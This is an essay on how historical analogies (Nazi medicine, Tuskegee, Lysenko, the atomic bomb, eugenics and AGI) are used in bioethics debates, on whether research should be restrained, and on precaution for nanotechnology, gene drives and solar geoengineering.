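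One link in Alexander's chain is well documented. Some of the staff who murdered patients went on to run death camps, as the government began using its organisation for killing patients to kill other people. Czech, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2023), a commission of 20 scholars convened by the medical journal The Lancet, conclude in *The Lancet Commission on medicine, Nazism, and the Holocaust* that this transfer of staff and methods contributed to the murder of 1.7 million Jews.

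Alexander also thought American doctors were in danger. He cited a hospital unit that took about 20 patients at a time and treated only those with good prospects. He called the step from steering the chronically ill away from good hospitals to killing them "long but nevertheless logical". Seventy-seven years later, American hospitals still consider patients' prospects, but this has not led them to kill the chronically ill. In 1972 Congress extended public insurance to almost everyone with kidney failure, a chronic and expensive disease.

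### The argument against assisted dying

Opponents of assisted dying still make an argument much like Alexander's. *Value-impregnated factual claims and slippery-slope arguments* sets out the usual version. The argument is that if the law lets doctors help dying patients end their lives, each extension of the law will shift society's moral standards a little, until doctors help people who are not dying and later kill people who never asked to die.

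Some countries have widened their laws on assisted dying. Belgium legalised euthanasia in 2002 and extended it to children in 2014. Canada legalised assisted dying in 2016 for people whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable. A Quebec court struck down that condition in 2019, and Parliament removed it in 2021. By 2023 about one in 20 deaths in Canada was assisted. But Oregon, which has allowed assisted dying since 1997, still limits it to people expected to die within six months. So the early steps are fairly likely, at least where courts treat the limits as discrimination.

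The most important step in the argument is from ending the lives of patients who ask to ending the lives of patients who don't, and the best evidence on it is from the Netherlands. Researchers there have surveyed doctors about their patients' deaths since 1990. Doctors reported ending a life without an explicit request in about 0.8% of deaths in 1990 and 0.2% in 2010, eight years after the euthanasia law took effect, whereas the argument predicts a rise. The figures rely on doctors' own accounts, and part of the fall may come from a growing use of deep sedation, but they make it hard to claim that legalisation led to more killing without consent.

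The Nazi killings are a weak analogy for euthanasia at a patient's request, under a law that makes doctors report the case. According to Alexander, the German experts who chose the victims never saw them and decided from a form that asked who paid for the patient's care and whether anyone visited. The families received false death certificates. *Euthanasia tactics* explains that the Nazis used terms such as "mercy death" to reduce public outrage.

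Czech and colleagues accept these differences but find one shared assumption, that a person's life has lost its quality or value. They also ask whether people under economic pressure choose freely, which is the strongest form of the worry. If a disabled woman asks to die because she cannot get help at home, the state has failed her, and people can object to this without mentioning the Nazis. Supporters of assisted dying can also appeal to the history, since state control over individual health decisions was typical of Nazi medicine.

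### Caplan and the Lancet Commission

In 2005 doctors in Florida removed the feeding tube of Terri Schiavo, who had severe brain damage, after a long legal fight within her family. Some members of Congress and religious leaders compared this with what the Nazis did to Jews in the camps. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan replied in a Science editorial, also available from Bioethics Today as *Misusing the Nazi Analogy*. He noted that the Nazis killed patients because they saw them as a drain on the economy and a threat to the nation's heredity, whereas the Schiavo dispute was about who could best represent her own wishes. Caplan thought that careless comparisons stop debate and make the Nazis' crimes seem less serious.

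He also rejected comparisons between stem cell research and the camp experiments. BioEdge's *Debate over nazi analogy continues* reports that the Christian broadcaster James Dobson made one soon afterwards, and that the local branch of the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, was among those who condemned him. Dobson's comparison points to a relevant similarity if an embryo has the same moral status as a prisoner. But supporters of the research deny that embryos have that status, so the comparison can persuade only people who already agree with him about embryos.

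Doctors joined the Nazi party in higher proportions than any other profession, and German medicine was among the most advanced in the world. Nazi doctors also had a code of ethics, which put the health of the German people above the individual and did not count millions of people as German. Czech and colleagues want every health professional to learn this history, partly because people often misremember it as the work of a few fanatics with bad science and no ethics, which is more comforting. Anyone looking for similar dangers today should therefore look at respected institutions as well as at fanatics.

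Caplan wrote that the ideas behind Nazi medicine have little to do with modern debates, while Czech and colleagues think those ideas hold lessons for almost every debate in medical ethics. The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Czech and colleagues' Commission says that modern reproductive medicine has "almost nothing in common" with the features that made Nazi eugenics clearly wrong. Its members mainly want doctors to study how their profession failed, and nothing in Caplan's editorial contradicts that.

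### Experiments on prisoners

At Dachau the SS doctor Sigmund Rascher and his colleagues used about 300 prisoners in experiments on exposure to cold, and 80 or 90 of them died. Rascher reported that ice water killed a person in 53 to 100 minutes. Alexander found from the records that it had taken from 80 minutes to five or six hours, and concluded that Rascher had altered his results to avoid criticism. Rascher's work would have been just as wrong if he had done it honestly, and Czech and colleagues note that some of the most brutal experiments followed a recognisable scientific logic.

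In August 1947 the American judges at Nuremberg convicted 16 of the 23 defendants and set out ten rules for research on people, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The first rule calls the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". Other rules let the subject stop the experiment and require researchers to avoid unnecessary suffering. Germany had already issued guidelines in 1931 that required consent, so written rules do little good if the government no longer protects the people they cover.

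The Nuremberg Code is an apt comparison for He Jiankui's embryo experiments, because his consent form misleadingly described the editing of couples' future children's genes as an AIDS vaccine project. The comparison is misleading for COVID-19 vaccination, although many opponents of vaccination made it. The Code covers experiments, and tens of thousands of volunteers had taken part in trials of the main vaccines before governments required anyone to have them. People can reasonably object to such requirements on other grounds.

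### Tuskegee

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began watching about 400 Black men with syphilis in Macon County, Alabama, to see how the disease progressed without treatment. Its doctors told the men that they had "bad blood" and described painful spinal taps as a special treatment. They also kept the men from getting penicillin after it became the standard cure in the 1940s. They had planned a study of about six months, but it lasted 40 years. In 1969 a government panel reviewed the study and recommended continuing it. It ended in 1972, after Peter Buxtun, an employee who had complained for years, gave documents to a reporter.

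The Tuskegee study is good evidence that researchers in a democracy can deceive people they consider inferior, and that respectable institutions can fail to stop them. The doctors published their findings in medical journals throughout. The Nuremberg Code was 25 years old when the study ended, but many American doctors thought it applied to Nazis and not to them. Tuskegee also illustrates Alexander's point about small beginnings better than his own example does. It ran for 40 years without anyone having to decide that it should, because nobody stopped it at any review.

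The deception in the Tuskegee syphilis study caused long-run societal harm, including to people who had nothing to do with the study. In 2018 the economists Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker estimated that news of the study reduced the life expectancy of 45-year-old Black men by up to a year and a half, because many of them began to avoid doctors.

The government didn't infect the men in the Tuskegee study with syphilis, though some people believe it did. American researchers did deliberately infect people in Guatemala in the 1940s. Today, it would be fair to compare Tuskegee to a company that sold embryo scores to Black couples without telling them that the scores work much less well for people of African ancestry. The harm would be far smaller, but the company would be exploiting its customers' trust in the same way.

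### Lysenko

Trofim Lysenko was a Soviet agronomist who rejected genetics and claimed that farmers could change the heredity of crops by changing their growing conditions. Stalin supported him. The plant geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, Lysenko's most eminent opponent, died in prison in 1943, and in 1948 the government suppressed genetics altogether. Thousands of biologists lost their jobs. Lysenko kept much of his influence until Nikita Khrushchev fell from power in 1964.

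Lysenko's career shows what happens when politicians decide which scientific theories are true and nobody can safely point out the mistakes. His case is an awkward precedent for critics of genetic technology, because his allies attacked genetics partly by linking it to eugenics and fascism. Hermann Muller, the left-wing eugenicist, was working in Moscow when he defended genetics against Lysenko in a public debate in 1936. He left the country the next year.

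A government that dismissed researchers for reporting that embryo editing was safe, or that it was dangerous, would be much closer to Lysenkoism than one that banned transferring edited embryos to the womb. Such a ban is not Lysenkoism, because it limits what clinics do and leaves scientists free to publish what they find. Even so, companies sometimes invoke Lysenko to oppose any regulation of research.

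### The atomic bomb

The physicists who urged the American government to study atomic weapons in 1939 feared that Germany would build them first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany would not. Joseph Rotblat left the bomb project, but almost all his colleagues stayed. In June 1945 a group in Chicago under James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place. Leo Szilard, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, collected about 70 signatures on a petition against using the bomb without first giving Japan a chance to surrender. In August the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

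The atomic bomb is good evidence that inventors' intentions are a poor guide to how others will use their work, and that a project can continue after the reason for starting it is gone. Dieter Egli hopes that his embryo research will make IVF safer, but he won't decide what clinics do with it. The scientists who worked on the bomb were also divided over using it. A panel that included Robert Oppenheimer told the government that it saw no acceptable alternative to military use. Even if the scientists had agreed, it is not obvious that they should have had the final say.

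Comparing embryo editing to the atomic bomb is misleading if it is meant to predict that powerful discoveries end in catastrophe. The army paid for the bomb, owned it and wanted it as a weapon. Embryo editing would reach the public through many clinics, and parents could refuse it and regulators could stop it.

### Does artificial intelligence inherit eugenic ideals?

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres linked eugenics to the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do almost any intellectual task a person can. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they argue that the goal of building AGI is rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition, and that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists remain widespread among the people pursuing it. TESCREAL is their acronym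 for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human beings, and effective altruism, which tries to use evidence to do the most good.

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises Gebru and Torres's evidence. They say that twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism and that the other movements have close ties to it. They also quote offensive remarks by leading figures and point to a preoccupation with IQ and support for Charles Murray, known for his claims about race and intelligence. *Whose Safety?* (2026) adds that the utopia these movements promise to all humanity leaves out Black people.

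Sharing an origin with eugenics doesn't show that a field shares its wrongs. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed the statistics of correlation largely to study heredity, and medical researchers now use these methods every day without adopting the two men's contempt for the poor. The claim about present attitudes is more serious, because contempt for supposedly inferior people was part of what made eugenics wrong. But Gebru and Torres also need to show that such attitudes affect what companies build and whom it harms. A few founders' offensive remarks are weak evidence about the thousands of engineers who work for them.

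Brennan objects in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the acronym turns some common assumptions into a single ideology. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he thinks it will kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths. Many effective altruists worry about advanced AI without being transhumanists. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) similarly separates the general idea of AI safety from particular versions of it, so someone can reject the objectionable versions and keep the idea.

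Gebru and Torres also object to the environmental damage caused by large AI systems, the exploitation of workers and the difficulty of testing a system that has no defined purpose. A company with no connection to eugenics could cause all these problems, so evidence of them does little to support the historical claim. The problems would need attention even if that claim were false.

| Analogy | Apt use | Misleading use |
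|---|---|---|
| Nazi killing of patients | Warning against officials who judge patients by their cost or usefulness | Equating a competent patient's request to die with murder |
| Nazi experiments and the Nuremberg Code | Objecting to research without free and informed consent | Calling an already tested vaccine an experiment |
| Tuskegee | Checking whether researchers deceive people with little power, and whether anyone can stop them | Claiming that the government infected the men, or that all medical research is a plot |
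| Lysenko | Opposing governments that punish scientists for their findings | Opposing all regulation of what laboratories and clinics do |
| The atomic bomb | Doubting that inventors can control how others use their work | Predicting that every powerful technology will end in disaster |
| Eugenics and AGI | Looking for contempt or discrimination in how companies build and use AI | Condemning the goal because of who first held related ideas |

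## Should research or debate be restrained because of what an idea may lead to?

Richard Feynman, who worked on the atomic bomb as a young physicist, thought he had been right to join the project but wrong not to reconsider once it was clear that Germany would not get the bomb first. Some critics of genetics think researchers should reconsider their work earlier, before any weapon or product exists, because a finding or an argument can itself be dangerous. They argue that a finding may give people a dangerous capability, that people may misuse it to demean a group, or that open discussion may make something unacceptable seem normal.

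### Dangerous capabilities

Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He deliberately excludes false information, so many of the eugenicists' claims about heredity would not count. He calls the genetic sequence of a deadly virus a data hazard, because someone could use it to make the virus. A general idea can also be a hazard, since a skilled person who learns that a fission bomb is possible can work out the details. Repeating public information can also do harm by showing an attacker which of many known weapons to concentrate on.

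In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked two journals to leave out the details but changed its mind in March 2012, and both papers appeared that year. Defenders of publication said the details would help people watching for dangerous mutations in wild viruses. By then the dispute had made it widely known that such a virus was possible, so withholding the data could not contain the idea.

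Fyodor Urnov's complaint that the Columbia embryo experiments were a how-to manual also concerns a data hazard. But the case for secrecy is much weaker than it is for a virus, because anyone who followed the manual would still need eggs, a clinic and a woman willing to carry the embryo, and a mistake would not spread from person to person.

Bostrom thinks the best response to a potentially harmful idea is often to do nothing rather than keep it secret, because ignorance has dangers too. He warns that secrecy has often served the people who keep the secrets. It can also backfire. Peter Wright's memoir *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls rather dull, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

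Some harms from true information call for a change of policy rather than limits on the information. If rich people knew for certain that their families would never need a safety net, they might stop supporting one. Genetic tests could also undermine private health insurance if people who learned they were at high risk bought more cover and drove up the price for everyone else. Bostrom points out that publicly funded health care would solve the insurance problem without hiding anyone's test results.

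### Findings that people will believe too readily

In *Unacceptable Images* and later chapters of his 2001 book *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that scientists should not pursue some research into differences between groups. He builds the argument on John Stuart Mill, who valued open debate because it helps people decide how to live. If research persuades a society that some of its members are inferior, those members may be less free to decide how to live.

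Suppose that scientists want to study whether women are naturally less suited to top jobs. Kitcher's argument needs five conditions:

1. Evidence for the claim would revive an old prejudice, while evidence against it would do little to remove what remains of that prejudice.
2. The revived prejudice would make women's lives worse, for instance by ending programmes that help them.
3. People tend to give the claim more credit than the evidence warrants.
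4. The evidence will probably be indecisive, so that a careful judge would put the claim's probability at about 50%.
5. Most people will treat that 50% as near certainty.

For example, the study might have an 80% chance of an indecisive result, a 10% chance of clear evidence for the claim and a 10% chance of clear evidence against it. The public would then believe the claim nine times out of ten. For women to break even, a clear refutation would have to do them nine times as much good as the belief does harm, but under the first condition it would do them almost none. Kitcher concludes that scientists should refrain if we ought not to make badly off people worse off.

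Kitcher's evidence for the bias comes from history. Since the skull measurers of the nineteenth century, scientists have repeatedly claimed to find natural inequalities. People have accepted each claim until someone laboriously exposed its errors, and after a pause a new version has appeared. Kitcher admits that showing the political effects in his first two conditions would take much more sociological work.

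One objection is that the same reasoning would have stopped Galileo and Darwin. Kitcher answers that they contradicted what nearly everyone believed, so people were biased against their ideas. Someone who claims that women are naturally unsuited to leadership is repeating what many people still privately think, even though it contradicts what people say in public. Another objection is that scientists have a right to free inquiry. Kitcher replies that respecting rights imposes burdens, and that people who are already disadvantaged should not have to bear most of them.

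The first condition is the weakest, because evidence for equality can have lasting influence. In 1972 the geneticist Richard Lewontin found that about 85% of human genetic variation lies within populations and only about 6% between the traditional races, and opponents of racism have cited this result ever since. The conditions are also in tension. A public so biased that it treats a 50% probability as certainty may well hold the prejudice already, so one more study would change little. Kitcher's best answer is that scientific approval makes a private prejudice respectable. *Contemporary Nativism, Scientific Texture, and the Moral Limits of Free Inquiry* also rejects the argument, on the ground that some of its premises are unconvincing.

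*Two Millian Arguments* offers a remedy that doesn't limit anyone's speech. It relies on the philosopher Helen Longino's view that scientists overcome bias by criticising each other's hypotheses and background assumptions. Such criticism could show that research on group differences doesn't support its conclusions. This is a good answer to bias among scientists, but Kitcher also worries about voters and officials, and he notes that books defending natural inequality usually outsell the rebuttals.

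*Should Some Knowledge Be Forbidden?* calls for tighter restrictions on research into the cognitive differences between races and sexes, because scientists have documented the harm that claims of inferiority do to women and Black people. Some of that evidence is disputed. In 2006 Ilan Dar-Nimrod and Steven Heine found that women who read that men are genetically better at mathematics did worse on a test than women who read that any gap came from experience. But a 2018 study of more than 2,000 Dutch pupils found no sign of a closely related effect, in which reminding girls of the stereotype lowers their scores.

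Kitcher himself opposes a ban. A child who asked why nobody may study racial differences in IQ would probably hear that everyone knows what the research would show. Withdrawing public money could have the same effect, and he concedes that even publishing his argument might. He also does not expect scientists to restrain themselves, because those drawn to the subject will tend to deny his premises. His argument may therefore be sound but have little practical use, except as a reason to demand better evidence when a mistake would hurt people.

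### The reaction to "Defending eugenics"

In *Defending eugenics* (*Monash Bioethics Review*, 2018), Jonathan Anomaly defended the principles behind *Buck v. Bell* and worried that educated, high-earning people in rich countries have too few children. He proposed free contraception and publicly funded genetic counselling, and saw some reason to license parents, though he thought corruption and black markets would be serious problems.

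That November the Australian Critical Race and Whiteness Studies Association sent the editors an open letter, which Allegra Laboratory's *PETITION* (2018) reproduces with well over a hundred signatures. The association's president, Alana Lentin, wrote that the article "normalizes" a practice long used against racialised people, and that forced sterilisation of Indigenous women continues in Canada. She saw racism in Anomaly's remark that Somali immigrants, rather than native-born Swedes, were keeping Sweden's birth rate up. He made the remark while asking whether parental leave raises birth rates, so it can be read innocently, although he had just called Western demographics "troubling". She concluded that it is "never the time" for a reputable journal to publish a defence of eugenics. The editors had not replied by 3 December, when Media Diversified (2018) reprinted the letter. Some activists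 also called for Anomaly to lose his job.

The philosopher Robert Wilson, who has worked with survivors of sterilisation in Alberta, replied in the same journal with *Eugenics Undefended* (2019). He accepted that parts of eugenics may be defensible, but objected that Anomaly's article was bad scholarship. He found no argument for eugenics in it, and its definition of eugenics mentioned producing people who thrive but not preventing the births of people with unwanted traits. Anomaly had also drawn moral principles from Buck's case without mentioning that she was probably not mentally disabled, or that she had entered the institution after a relative of her foster parents raped her.

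Veit, Anomaly, Singer, Francesca Minerva and two others argued in a 2021 reply that silencing reasoned defences of eugenics makes it easier to forget the history and repeat it. They feared that critics would never accept that a defender had engaged "sufficiently" with the critics' work until he gave up his view. Wilson (2021), in *Eugenics offended*, objected that he had never tried to close the debate and had named Singer among the philosophers whose defences were worth discussing.

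Wilson is right about this. Editors in every field reject papers that ignore the relevant scholarship, and this isn't censorship if they treat critics of eugenics the same way. But Lentin's rule would exclude careful defences of eugenics as well as careless ones. On the broad definitions of eugenics that some bioethicists use, it would even exclude a defence of screening for Tay-Sachs disease.

The claim about normalisation is a forecast, like a slippery-slope argument, and nobody seems to have measured whether such articles make readers more tolerant of eugenics. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Bioethics has Always Been Eugenic* (2021) takes the 2021 reply as confirmation that academic bioethics normalises both eugenic speech and eugenic practice. Anomaly does hope for something like this. He now works in the industry, where Free Radicals' *Selecting the Superman?* introduces him as a co-founder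 of Herasight. He predicts a "preference cascade", in which people who privately approve of embryo selection say so once others do. But better genetic databases and paying customers have probably done far more to advance the practice than an article in a small journal.

Protest can also spread the idea it opposes. Singer says his book *Practical Ethics* sold more copies in Germany in the year after disability activists stopped him from lecturing there in 1989 than in the previous five years. Minerva received death threats over a 2012 article that defended killing some newborns. She, Singer and Jeff McMahan later founded the *Journal of Controversial Ideas*, which lets authors use pseudonyms.

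### Journals and harm to groups

Research ethics has mainly protected the people who take part in a study. In June 2022 *Nature* published *Science must overcome its racist legacy*, an article by four guest editors (Nobles, Womack and colleagues, 2022) on how science had reinforced racist beliefs. The journal also announced guidelines meant to prevent harm to whole populations, as Horizons' *More ethics in human research* reports. That August, the *Nature Human Behaviour* editorial *Science must respect the dignity and rights of all humans* (2022) discussed groups that take no part in a study but could be harmed by its publication. In a passage that Quillette (2022) quotes, the editorial raises the concern that a study might stigmatise a group "inadvertently" or help to justify undermining its rights.

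The publisher's *Editorial principles and guidance* states that researchers should be free from censorship and must avoid preventable harm. The journal's editor, Stavroula Kousta, rejected the view that scientific merit should be the only test, according to BioEdge's *Is politics invading a leading science journal?*. The psychologist Steven Pinker called the journal "an enforcer of a political creed", according to City Journal. The journalist Jesse Singal (2022), in *It Is Bad To Alter Or Retract Published Research*, accepted some of the advice, such as defining human categories precisely, but thought the guidance's main purpose was to give editors more grounds for rejecting papers.

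The critics have the better argument about sound studies. Suppose that a school programme for a minority group has no effect, and that by chance ten good studies show a small gain and ten show a small loss. If editors reject six of the studies showing a loss because they might stigmatise the group, readers will find ten studies showing a gain and only four showing a loss. The government may then keep paying for a useless programme, and the mistake will harm the children it was meant to help.

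Extra scrutiny is easier to defend. A 2020 study in *Nature Communications* found that young scientists with female mentors went on to write less influential papers. After protests the editors ordered a further review. The reviewers doubted that writing papers together was a good measure of mentoring, and the authors retracted the study about five weeks after it appeared. The protests exposed a weakness, but a study that favoured female mentors might have had the same weakness and escaped a second review. Editors should therefore apply the higher standard whatever a study finds.

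### Scientists who keep quiet

Formal rules are only a small part of the restraint on research. In *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, Clark, Jussim, Frey and 36 co-authors (2023) argue that scientists themselves do much of the censoring, often out of concern for others. One co-author, Musa al-Gharbi (2023), lists curbing misinformation and protecting vulnerable groups among the motives. Another, Karl Aquino, told UBC Sauder that scientists also want to protect their own reputations, and may steer a colleague away from a finding that could lose the colleague a job.

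The paper is a review and a call for more research, and the team had a point of view. Heterodox Academy (2023) says that 24 of the 39 authors belonged to the organisation, which campaigns for open inquiry. Al-Gharbi says that a published critic showed the behaviour the paper describes. If disagreeing with a theory counts as evidence for it, the theory becomes hard to test.

The survey evidence is still worrying. Inside Higher Ed reports the paper's finding that 25% of faculty at four-year American institutions said they were "very" or "extremely" likely to censor themselves in academic publications. The figure measures what people expect to do, and some of what they leave out may be weak work they were right to drop. A 2024 survey of 470 American psychology professors, by Cory Clark and co-authors, is more informative. For each of ten taboo conclusions, some professors were certain it was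 true and others were certain it was false. Those who leaned towards believing the conclusions said they censored themselves more, so the consensus may look firmer in print than it is. Most of the professors opposed using moral concerns as a reason to suppress research.

Pressure to restrict research also comes from the right. In 2003 a conservative group circulated a list of federal grants for research on sex and drug use. Joanna Kempner later surveyed 82 of the scientists affected, and about a quarter had dropped whole topics. In 2025 the National Institutes of Health cancelled hundreds of grants, many of them on transgender health or racial differences in health. Anyone who wants officials to have the power to block research that harms society should expect their opponents to use that power one day.

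### Errors that hurt a group

In 1999 researchers published a formula for estimating kidney function from a blood test. It raised the result by about a fifth for Black patients because, in the mostly white study behind it, Black participants had better kidney function on average than white participants with the same blood test result. People explained the difference by saying that Black people have more muscle. The adjustment made many Black patients look healthier than they were and could delay their placement on the transplant list. By the spring of 2024, after specialists had adopted a formula that ignores race, the American transplant system had credited more than 14,000 Black patients with extra waiting time, averaging about two years each.

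A careless claim about a racial difference did serious harm here for two decades to people who had no say in the research. But doctors could correct the formula only because other researchers went on comparing Black and white patients, which a rule against studying racial differences would have prevented. Kitcher's conditions would have allowed this later work, because scientists can settle the question by measuring kidney function directly. They cannot yet do the same for claims about inborn differences in intelligence between races.

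## How far do these arguments carry to other new technologies?

If building a small version of something is the only way to learn whether a large one is safe, a ban on building it can be as harmful as a ban on studying it. The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 avoided this problem because they could work with small amounts in closed rooms. Five questions show how closely another technology resembles theirs. Can people contain it? Can they test for harm on a small scale? Can they reverse its use? Can so few people make it that an agreement among them would hold? Might it displace a better effort? Precautionary arguments depend mainly on the first four questions, and moral-hazard arguments on the fifth.

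Recombinant DNA did well on all five. Weakened bacteria died outside the laboratory, a few hundred scientists could do the work, and nobody regarded the insulin that engineered insulin replaced, which came from slaughtered pigs and cattle, as a better effort. Nanoparticles, gene drives and mirror-image bacteria do worse. Nanoparticles are less than about 100 billionths of a metre across. A gene drive is a genetic change that passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring instead of half. Mirror-image bacteria, which nobody has made, would be built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life.

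| Technology | Containment | Small-scale tests | Reversal | Few actors | Better effort at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1975 | Good | Yes | Usually | Yes | None |
| Nanoparticles | Good in factories, poor after sale | Yes, but some harms take decades | Sales can stop, but particles remain | No | Seldom any |
| Gene drives | Cages only | In cages, but a field test might spread | Doubtful | Yes, so far | Bed nets, drugs and vaccines |
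| Solar geoengineering | None | For the particles, not the climate | Easy at first, dangerous later | Fairly few | Cutting emissions |
| Mirror bacteria | Unreliable | For the molecules only | Probably impossible | Yes, for now | None |
| The most advanced AI | Imperfect | Partly | Only if the developer keeps control of the model | Yes, but others follow within months | Disputed |

### Nanotechnology

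In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* called *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were dangerous in a way that nuclear weapons were not, because their products might copy themselves and a small group could make them without rare materials. He wanted people to give up the most dangerous lines of research, and thought this was possible because the United States had abandoned biological weapons.

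The engineer Eric Drexler calculated in 1986 that if a microscopic machine and its copies could each copy themselves every 1,000 seconds, there would be 68 billion of them after ten hours, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth. They would run out of materials long before that, as bacteria do, and some bacteria already double almost as fast. No one has built such a machine, and the chemist Richard Smalley doubted that it was possible. Drexler himself argued in 2004 that factories working at this scale would not need machines that could survive and copy themselves outside the factory.

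In 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian organisation, asked governments to stop the commercial production of new nanomaterials for ordinary products because so little was known about their effects on health. The next year Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering rejected a moratorium. They advised factories and laboratories to treat manufactured nanoparticles as hazardous, and wanted to prohibit the deliberate release of free particles into the environment until research showed that the benefits outweighed the risks. Much like the Asilomar scheme, this combined light rules for contained work with a temporary ban on the one irreversible use.

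Small tests have since justified some of the caution. In 2008 researchers in Edinburgh injected carbon nanotubes into mice and found that long ones caused inflammation much like that from asbestos, while short or tangled ones did not. A general moratorium would have treated both kinds alike. The European Union now requires labels on cosmetics that contain nanomaterials. In 2022 it banned titanium dioxide as a food colouring, partly because of its nanoparticles, after its food safety agency said it could no longer rule out damage to DNA. The ban follows the Wingspread idea that the seller must prove safety, and little was lost because the additive only made food whiter.

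The graded rules of 1975 for engineered bacteria transferred quite well to nanoparticles. The biological barriers did not, because nanoparticles can't be bred to die outside the factory, but such barriers matter less for particles that don't multiply. The remaining difficulty is that harm may take a long time to appear. Cancers from asbestos usually appear decades after exposure, so a few years without apparent harm after a nanoparticle product goes on sale are weaker evidence of safety than the same period with engineered bacteria.

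### Gene drives and engineered wild species

An animal normally passes each of its two copies of a gene to about half its offspring. A modern gene drive cuts the other copy, and the cell repairs the cut by copying in the drive. If the drive always works and does the animal no harm, the share of ordinary copies in the population falls from 1 − q to (1 − q)² in a generation, where q is the drive's share. A drive that starts at 1% reaches 47% after six generations and 99% after nine, while an ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at about 1%. Malaria mosquitoes can go through roughly ten generations in a year.

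In 2018 Andrea Crisanti's group at Imperial College London tested a gene drive that makes female mosquitoes sterile when they inherit two copies. It spread through caged populations within 7 to 11 generations, and the populations then died out. The paradox of precaution is acute here. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children, so a decade of delay might lead to a great many deaths. But a drive might also spread to a related species, or remove an insect that other animals need.

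Asilomar's step-by-step method works for gene drives while the mosquitoes are caged. But a field trial of a strong drive may turn into full use without anyone deciding on it, because a few escaped mosquitoes could in theory spread the drive across a continent. Researchers have proposed second drives to overwrite the first, but these would leave engineered DNA in the wild and might fail. A better answer is to design drives that die out after some generations, which would make something like a small field test possible again.

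The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments, charities and Indigenous peoples' organisations, voted on two motions on these questions in Abu Dhabi in October 2025. The first, *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (IUCN, 2025), invoked the precautionary principle in its Rio wording and asked members not to consider releasing modified wild organisms that could reproduce and spread in nature. It lost by one vote, according to GMWatch's *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025). The second, a policy on synthetic biology, passed with 88%, according to Revive & Restore's *Innovation Wins*. IUCN (2025) describes it as the first global policy on synthetic biology and conservation. The Breakthrough Institute's *Breakthrough Applauds International Union for Conservation of Nature* (2025) reports that the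 policy followed eight years of debate and calls for case-by-case decisions.

Both sides overstated the result. GMWatch published a report that called it a victory for lobbyists and a loss for nature, while Revive & Restore, which promotes genetic methods in conservation, said that members had chosen "evidence over fear". A policy of judging each case separately does not approve any release. Even the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *IUCN WCC 2025 Outcome Statement* (2025) said it was "not a blanket endorsement". IUCN's votes also do not bind governments.

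The defeated motion's weakness was its claim that engineering wild species is irreversible. This is plausible for a mosquito with a strong gene drive, but much less so for a chestnut tree engineered to resist blight, which takes years to produce seed and which foresters can find and cut down. At a 2025 meeting at Asilomar, held fifty years after the first, participants discussed safety levels for organisms outside containment, with different levels for farms and wild places. GMWatch reports that by the last day some wanted to rename the scheme to reflect benefits as well. Under a scheme of this kind, the chestnut and the mosquito could be assigned to different levels.

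Asilomar's other great advantage was that the scientists' own institutions had control, which is lost once an organism can cross a border. Burkina Faso's government shut down the Target Malaria research project in August 2025, shortly after the project had released modified mosquitoes without a gene drive. The government could stop the project on its own territory, but it could not have kept out gene-drive mosquitoes released by a neighbouring country.

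Moral hazard is also a realistic worry, because governments have relaxed before when malaria seemed beaten. After years of spraying houses with DDT, Sri Lanka recorded only 17 cases in 1963 and cut back its programme, but in 1969 it recorded more than half a million. If a gene drive nearly eliminated malaria and donors stopped paying for nets and clinics, mosquitoes that had evolved resistance to the drive could cause a similar epidemic among people who had lost their immunity. Continuing to pay for surveillance and treatment after the drive succeeds would guard against this, and would be much cheaper than giving up the drive.

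### Experiments with sunlight

In 2021 researchers at Harvard planned to fly a balloon over Sweden to test equipment for the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment. On a later flight they hoped to release a tiny amount of reflective particles and measure how they behaved. The researchers postponed the test that spring after objections from Indigenous Sami leaders and environmental groups, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

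The objectors feared that experiments would lead step by step to use of the technology, and that politicians would put off cutting emissions in the meantime. They did not claim that a small release of dust would hurt anyone. In 1975, by contrast, biologists feared the experiments themselves, and safety cabinets could reduce that danger. A balloon crew's precautions cannot control what politicians may do.

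In 2022 Frank Biermann and colleagues proposed an international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering. Governments would promise not to fund its development, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents on it or use it, and would oppose its promotion in international bodies. More than 500 academics have signed in support. The proposal's main precautionary argument is political. Governments would have to keep sunlight-reflecting particles in the air for decades or longer, no existing institution could fairly decide how much to use, and poor countries might suffer from changes in rainfall caused by richer countries' decisions.

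Some governments have acted on their own. Mexico said in 2023 that it would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments after an American start-up, Make Sunsets, launched balloons containing sulphur dioxide there without permission. Tennessee in 2024 and Florida in 2025 passed bans, with support from people who believe that aircraft trails are secret chemical spraying. In May 2025, by contrast, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including a few small outdoor experiments. One plan was to expose milligrams of mineral dust to the stratosphere and bring all of it back.

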